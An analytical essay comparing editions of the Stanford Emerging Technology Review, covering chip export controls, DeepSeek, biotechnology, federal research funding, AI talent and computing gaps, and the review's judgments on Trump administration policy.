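US policy had begun to shift before the 2026 edition appeared. Its AI chapter describes reports from August 2025 of an arrangement under which Nvidia and AMD, another US chip company, could sell certain chips to China and give the US government 15 percent of the revenue. The chip chapter also covers August 2025 but describes only tighter controls.

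A revenue share does not address the security argument, because the chips are just as useful to the Chinese military. It is more consistent with the argument about dependence, because Chinese companies that can buy Nvidia's chips have less reason to switch to domestic ones.

### DeepSeek and frontier bias

The AI chapter of the 2026 edition says that open models and more efficient training may erode the effect of export controls. Once a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, people elsewhere can use the model without the computing power needed to train it. American policymakers therefore have to decide whether to restrain rivals, speed up innovation and adoption at home, or attempt both.

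In the same chapter, the Stanford Emerging Technology Review describes the United States as pushing the technical frontier while China spreads existing AI through education, manufacturing, government and other sectors. It judges that China is seeking the network advantages that come from having many users. It gives no adoption figures for either country, so this is an expert characterisation and not a measurement.

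The distinction is related to what the review calls frontier bias, the tendency to focus on the newest technology and overlook important uses of older ones. The 2025 and 2026 editions share most of their examples. Inexpensive commercial drones have significantly affected the war in Ukraine, and some seventy-five million AK-47 rifles remain in use because the design is cheap, simple and durable. Russia has responded to US sanctions on advanced chips by controlling its weapons with chips designed for home and commercial use. Export controls that cover only the best chips do little against such weapons.

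In the 2026 edition, the review's co-chairs added a discussion of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. They call the release of its language model a "cautionary tale" showing that there are many paths to success and that some don't require American companies' most advanced computing resources.

DeepSeek does not fit the idea as well as the rifle does, because its model was a new technology, one the co-chairs themselves call a "breakthrough". It challenged the assumption that an advanced model needs the most advanced hardware. The AI chapter still describes computing capacity as a critical strategic resource, and the setbacks that Horowitz and colleagues report suggest that China has not escaped that constraint. Efficient training lets a developer do more with its chips, but a developer with more chips can use the same methods.

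The foreword also cites a 2025 Hoover Institution study by Amy Zegart, one of the co-chairs, and Emerson Johnston, which found that more than half of the leading researchers behind DeepSeek's model had been educated and trained entirely in China. Export controls on hardware do not affect this source of talent. The study covers one company, so it cannot show how common such careers are in Chinese AI as a whole. The finding also complicates the editors' proposal to attract more foreign talent, because many of these researchers reached the frontier without studying in the United States.

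### Biotechnology

The 2026 edition suggests that the West can still hold China back in chips for a time, but it is more pessimistic about biotechnology. According to Stanford University's executive summary, China is using its two decades of investment in the field "to secure global leadership", while the United States is not carrying out its strategies well and has relied too heavily on private investment for foundational work.

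According to the summary, the United States risks biotechnological surprise and a loss of "biotechnology sovereignty" unless it takes "swift and ambitious actions". The summary does not define "biotechnology sovereignty", but it presumably means the ability to develop and make important biological products without depending on a rival. China seeks the same kind of independence in chips. Export controls would offer little protection against such a loss, because they can withhold only what the United States already has.

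## Policy advice in reports that say they give none

In the *Foreword* to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), the co-chairs write that they "offer no specific policy recommendations" and that this is "by design". They explain that Washington is full of reports whose recommendations people soon forgot. They want the review to be a reference work for successive generations of policymakers, and they describe its mission as "informing, not advocating".

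The co-chairs stated the rule in almost the same words in the first edition, in Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Foreword* (2023). In the 2025 Stanford University foreword, they added the phrase about informing and acknowledged that some of them write about policy and advise on it.

The rule therefore covers the report but not the people who present it, so any advice a senator or professor gives at a launch event is their own. Contributors launched the 2025 edition in a Senate office building on 25 February 2025. The invitation, on the page for Hoover Institution's *Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2025* (2025), advertised a discussion of how the United States could "seize opportunities, mitigate risks" and keep its innovation system thriving. The Hoover Institution listed Senators Todd Young and John Hickenlooper among the planned speakers, and it listed two other senators for the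 2026 edition's debut on 28 January 2026.

The editions have no lists of recommendations to compare, but their rule against "specific" recommendations still allows general ones. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026 says in its chapter on crosscutting themes that the United States "urgently needs" to improve science education, give skilled immigrants better ways to stay and invest more in human capital. This advice names no bill, agency or sum of money, so it keeps to the letter of the rule.

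At least one prominent reader has treated the review as a source of policy ideas. In *A New Golden Age of American Innovation*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, credits it with "highlighting policies that could preserve and advance America's technological edge". He is a friendly reader, since the Council produces a podcast with the SETR team.

The advice is clearest on research funding. The 2026 executive summary describes sustained investment as "essential" in its takeaways on quantum technology, calls for new funding mechanisms in those on materials science, and says in those on energy that US technology leadership depends partly on sustained research money. The 2025 takeaways on robotics called for a "major push" from the federal government and the private sector, but the 2026 robotics takeaways do not.

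### The case for research funding

The co-chairs begin their argument with basic research, which studies how things work without a foreseeable commercial use. It can take decades and often fails. Companies later build products on the published results, but their investors want earlier returns and will not pay for the research. The co-chairs conclude that only the federal government can make such large, risky investments. One of their examples is Google, which grew out of a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant to Stanford professors studying digital libraries in 1993, when the web had about a hundred sites.

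The main statistic in all three forewords is the fall in federal spending on research and development (R&D) from 1.86 percent of GDP in 1964 to 0.66 percent in 2016. But the 2026 chapter on crosscutting themes has a newer figure, 0.63 percent for 2022, which suggests that most of the decline happened before 2016.

The comparison also makes the decline look steeper than other starting points would, because 1964 was the peak. Federal R&D fell to about a third of its former share of GDP, but the US economy has more than tripled since 1964, so the government now spends more on R&D in real terms. The figure includes applied work and development as well as the basic research that the co-chairs want to protect.

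The editors also write that the CHIPS Act's planned increases in funding for basic research "were subsequently scrapped". The chapter on crosscutting themes describes a smaller shortfall. It says the act authorised about $53 billion for basic research, which permitted the spending but did not supply the money, and Congress then provided $39 billion. The $53 billion figure is very close to the $52.7 billion that the act set aside for chips, so the editors may have confused the two.

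In 2025 the Commerce Department voided a $7.4 billion award of CHIPS Act research funds to Natcast, a nonprofit created to run a national chip research centre. The appropriation remained in force, so the department could still spend the money on other research.

### The projection for China

The 2023 foreword did not compare American and Chinese research budgets. In 2025 the co-chairs wrote that China's investment in basic research was rising six times faster than America's and would probably overtake American investment "within a decade". In 2026 they kept the sixfold figure but brought the date forward to the end of the decade, "if current trends continue". The chapter on crosscutting themes still has "within a decade".

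A new chart supports the earlier date. The co-chairs took data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development on each country's basic research spending from 2012 to 2024 and extended the rate of change into the 2030s. They do not say whether they held the percentage growth or the yearly dollar increase constant, and the choice can move the date by years.

Suppose that country A spends $100 billion a year and country B spends $50 billion. In the first year, A's spending grows by 2 percent and B's by 12 percent, six times as fast. If both keep growing at those rates, B overtakes A after about seven and a half years. If they instead keep adding the first year's amounts, $2 billion and $6 billion, it takes twelve and a half years.

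The co-chairs state in a note that the projection leaves out the cuts to federal research that the Trump administration had proposed for fiscal year 2026. Those cuts would have brought the date forward. Because the projection extends a trend, it also cannot predict a slowdown in Chinese spending, which would push the date back.

The chart also includes more than government funding. It shows gross domestic expenditure, which counts research that companies and other funders pay for. Froman misses this when he writes that the Chinese government's spending is growing at six times the rate of the US government's. He uses the number, which comes from a report that does not advocate policies, to urge President Trump not to cut federal research.

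### What Congress decided

The co-chairs warned that budget proposals would further cut the NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Congress rejected most of these cuts. *Congress set to reject Trump’s major budget cuts to NSF* (Mervis, 2026) reports that the White House had asked for a 55 percent cut to the NSF, but lawmakers agreed on 3.4 percent and held its research account at $7.18 billion. That left the agency with $8.75 billion, according to AERA's *FY 2026 Appropriations Packages Advanced for Federal Education Research Agencies* (2026).

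The president signed the NSF budget on 23 January 2026, five days before the third edition's scheduled launch, and the NIH budget on 3 February. *NIH and most science agencies funded for FY2026* (2026), by STM, an association of academic publishers, puts the NIH increase at about 1 percent, which is probably a small cut after inflation.

The same law cut the Defense Department's basic research budget by about 5 percent and raised its applied research budget by 15 percent. The co-chairs fear that funders will neglect work with no foreseeable use, and this shift supports that concern better than the NSF figures do.

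An appropriation also does not guarantee that researchers receive the money on time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Gil on the Hill February 2026* (2026) describes how the dispute shifted in February to how agencies would distribute and regulate the funds. The warning in the foreword accurately described the proposals, but readers who took it as a forecast would have expected far larger cuts than Congress made.

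### AI talent and computing

The co-chairs see AI as the field where universities are losing ground fastest. In 2023 they reported that two-thirds of new AI PhDs from US universities had gone to industry in 2020. The 2025 and 2026 forewords put the share at more than 70 percent in 2022. The figures come from different sources, and the later one also covers Canada, so the difference between them is weak evidence of a trend. The chart in the 2025 edition is more informative because it uses a single series, in which industry's share rises from 2010 to 2022 and academia's ends at about 20 percent.

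The co-chairs infer that fewer professors will remain to teach the next generation. But universities could hire more AI researchers than before, even with a smaller share of graduates, if the total number of graduates grew fast enough.

The reports compare two purchases of computing power from 2024. Princeton University planned to buy 300 advanced Nvidia chips for about $9 million, while Meta planned to have 350,000 of the same chips, more than a thousand times as many, at an estimated cost of $10 billion. One university's purchase does not measure all academic computing, but even several dozen purchases of that size would hardly narrow the gap.

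The co-chairs worry that research will follow commercial interests and that outsiders will find it harder to study the weaknesses and risks of large models. The US has already outlined a public remedy, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme to give researchers outside large companies access to computing power and data. Its planned budget was $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year.

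Companies invested $27 billion in AI in 2023, about sixty times NAIRR's yearly budget. That must be a narrow count, since the 2025 edition's figure for AI start-ups in the same year is more than three times as large. NAIRR could not close a gap of this size, but it could pay for independent tests of existing models, which need far less computing power than training new ones.

### Judgments on the Trump administration

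Three of the 2026 takeaways describe choices by the Trump administration. None has a direct counterpart in 2025, so the table pairs each with the 2025 takeaway closest in subject.

| Field | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | The largest near-term cuts in emissions will come from a cleaner electricity grid and from electrifying cars and heating | The United States has moved from climate urgency to energy dominance, and from renewables and electric vehicles to fission, coal and natural gas |
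| Digital currency | A central bank digital currency could bring more people into the financial system, and the United States may benefit from a cautious approach | The United States prefers privately issued digital assets and promotes stablecoins and other cryptocurrencies |
| Space | Nations are racing to establish a permanent presence on the Moon, and the first to arrive may be able to keep others out | The administration favours human exploration of the Moon and Mars at the expense of science, which may put US superiority at risk |

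In its energy takeaway, the 2025 edition assumed that the goal was to reduce emissions. The 2026 edition instead describes an "energy trilemma", in which a country must balance reliability, affordability and cleanliness. It reports the administration's change of course without criticising it and adds that other countries are also putting energy security ahead of decarbonisation.

The takeaway on digital currency is similarly neutral. A central bank digital currency is digital money issued by a state's central bank, while stablecoins are issued by private companies and designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. The 2025 edition names a benefit of central bank digital currencies and suggests that the United States could learn from other countries' experiments. The 2026 edition does not mention that benefit, and describes stablecoins as a vehicle for "financial innovation and resilience",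 the purpose their supporters give.

Only the space takeaway is openly critical. It combines factual claims, a forecast and a value judgment, and each needs a different kind of check.

The administration changed NASA's priorities and planned large cuts to its budget and staff. As evidence, Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Space* (2026) cites the loss of about four thousand NASA employees, a fifth of the workforce. Its description of the new priorities is incomplete. The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, February 2026* (2026) reports that the administration's first NASA budget also "took an axe to Artemis", the agency's programme to return people to the Moon.

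The authors write that the trend "may risk" America's long-term superiority in talent and technology. This forecast has no date or measure, so no single event could refute it. One of its premises has weakened because Congress cut NASA's 2026 budget by only 1.6 percent, to $24.4 billion, including $7.25 billion for science, according to NASA Watch (2026). The concern about talent has more support, because the employees had already left by then. The University of Washington's *Final FY26 Appropriations Bills Released* (2026) describes Congress's effort to rebuild staffing at federal agencies, but experienced people may not return. The next White House request again included cuts to NASA. According to R&D World, the agency's administrator, Jared Isaacman, argued that NASA could absorb them because Congress had already provided roughly $10 billion through a separate law.

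The 2026 takeaway also implies that robotic missions and space science contribute more to American superiority than sending people to the Moon does. This ranking is a judgment, and a supporter of the administration could accept all the facts and still reject it, citing the review itself. The 2025 takeaway warned that the first nation on the Moon might shut others out, and the body of the 2026 chapter still describes a first-mover advantage there.

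The authors are therefore most critical where the administration planned to cut research. This may reflect a common editorial line, or it may be because different professors wrote each chapter and those in space science had the most direct experience of the cuts.

### Stanford's interest in the answer

A university that argues for federal research money stands to gain from it. American universities spent $108.8 billion on R&D in 2023, and the federal government paid 55 percent of that, or about $60 billion. The space chapter, for example, praises a navigation system that a Stanford laboratory developed for NASA's Starling mission and also warns against cuts to NASA's science.

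The Stanford Emerging Technology Review does not address the university's financial stake. Its discussion of hype comes closest, acknowledging the faculty's "broad optimism" about research in their own fields and calling it "hardly surprising", because people who devote their careers to a technology tend to believe in it. In the 2026 foreword, the co-chairs also concede that universities must regain the public's trust and that cosmetic changes will not be enough.

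Evidence from outside Stanford is a better test of the argument. *Government Funding the Unsung Hero of Innovation and Progress* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, cites a 2023 study by Fieldhouse and Mertens that attributes about a quarter of the growth in business productivity since the Second World War to non-defence federal R&D and estimates the returns to society at 150 to 300 percent. Even if the true returns were half as large, the case for public funding would be strong. But the estimates cover many kinds of past spending, so they do not establish that universities are the best place to spend additional money.

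People who agree on the need for more money disagree on that question. *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 5* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, calls higher federal funding "necessary but not sufficient". It recommends a new model that serves the technology needs of strategically important industries and directly benefits firms in the United States. It also argues that the government cannot rely on interest groups to bring about the change.

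The SETR editors defend the existing model by arguing that companies now do mostly applied, proprietary research and federal laboratories work on specific missions, while universities publish openly across many subjects. Open publication lets other scientists build on the results, but it also gives Chinese companies the same access as American ones, and the editors themselves stress how quickly technology spreads abroad. Stanford's interest therefore matters more for the claim that universities should continue to do so much public research on their present terms than for the claim that such research is worth funding.
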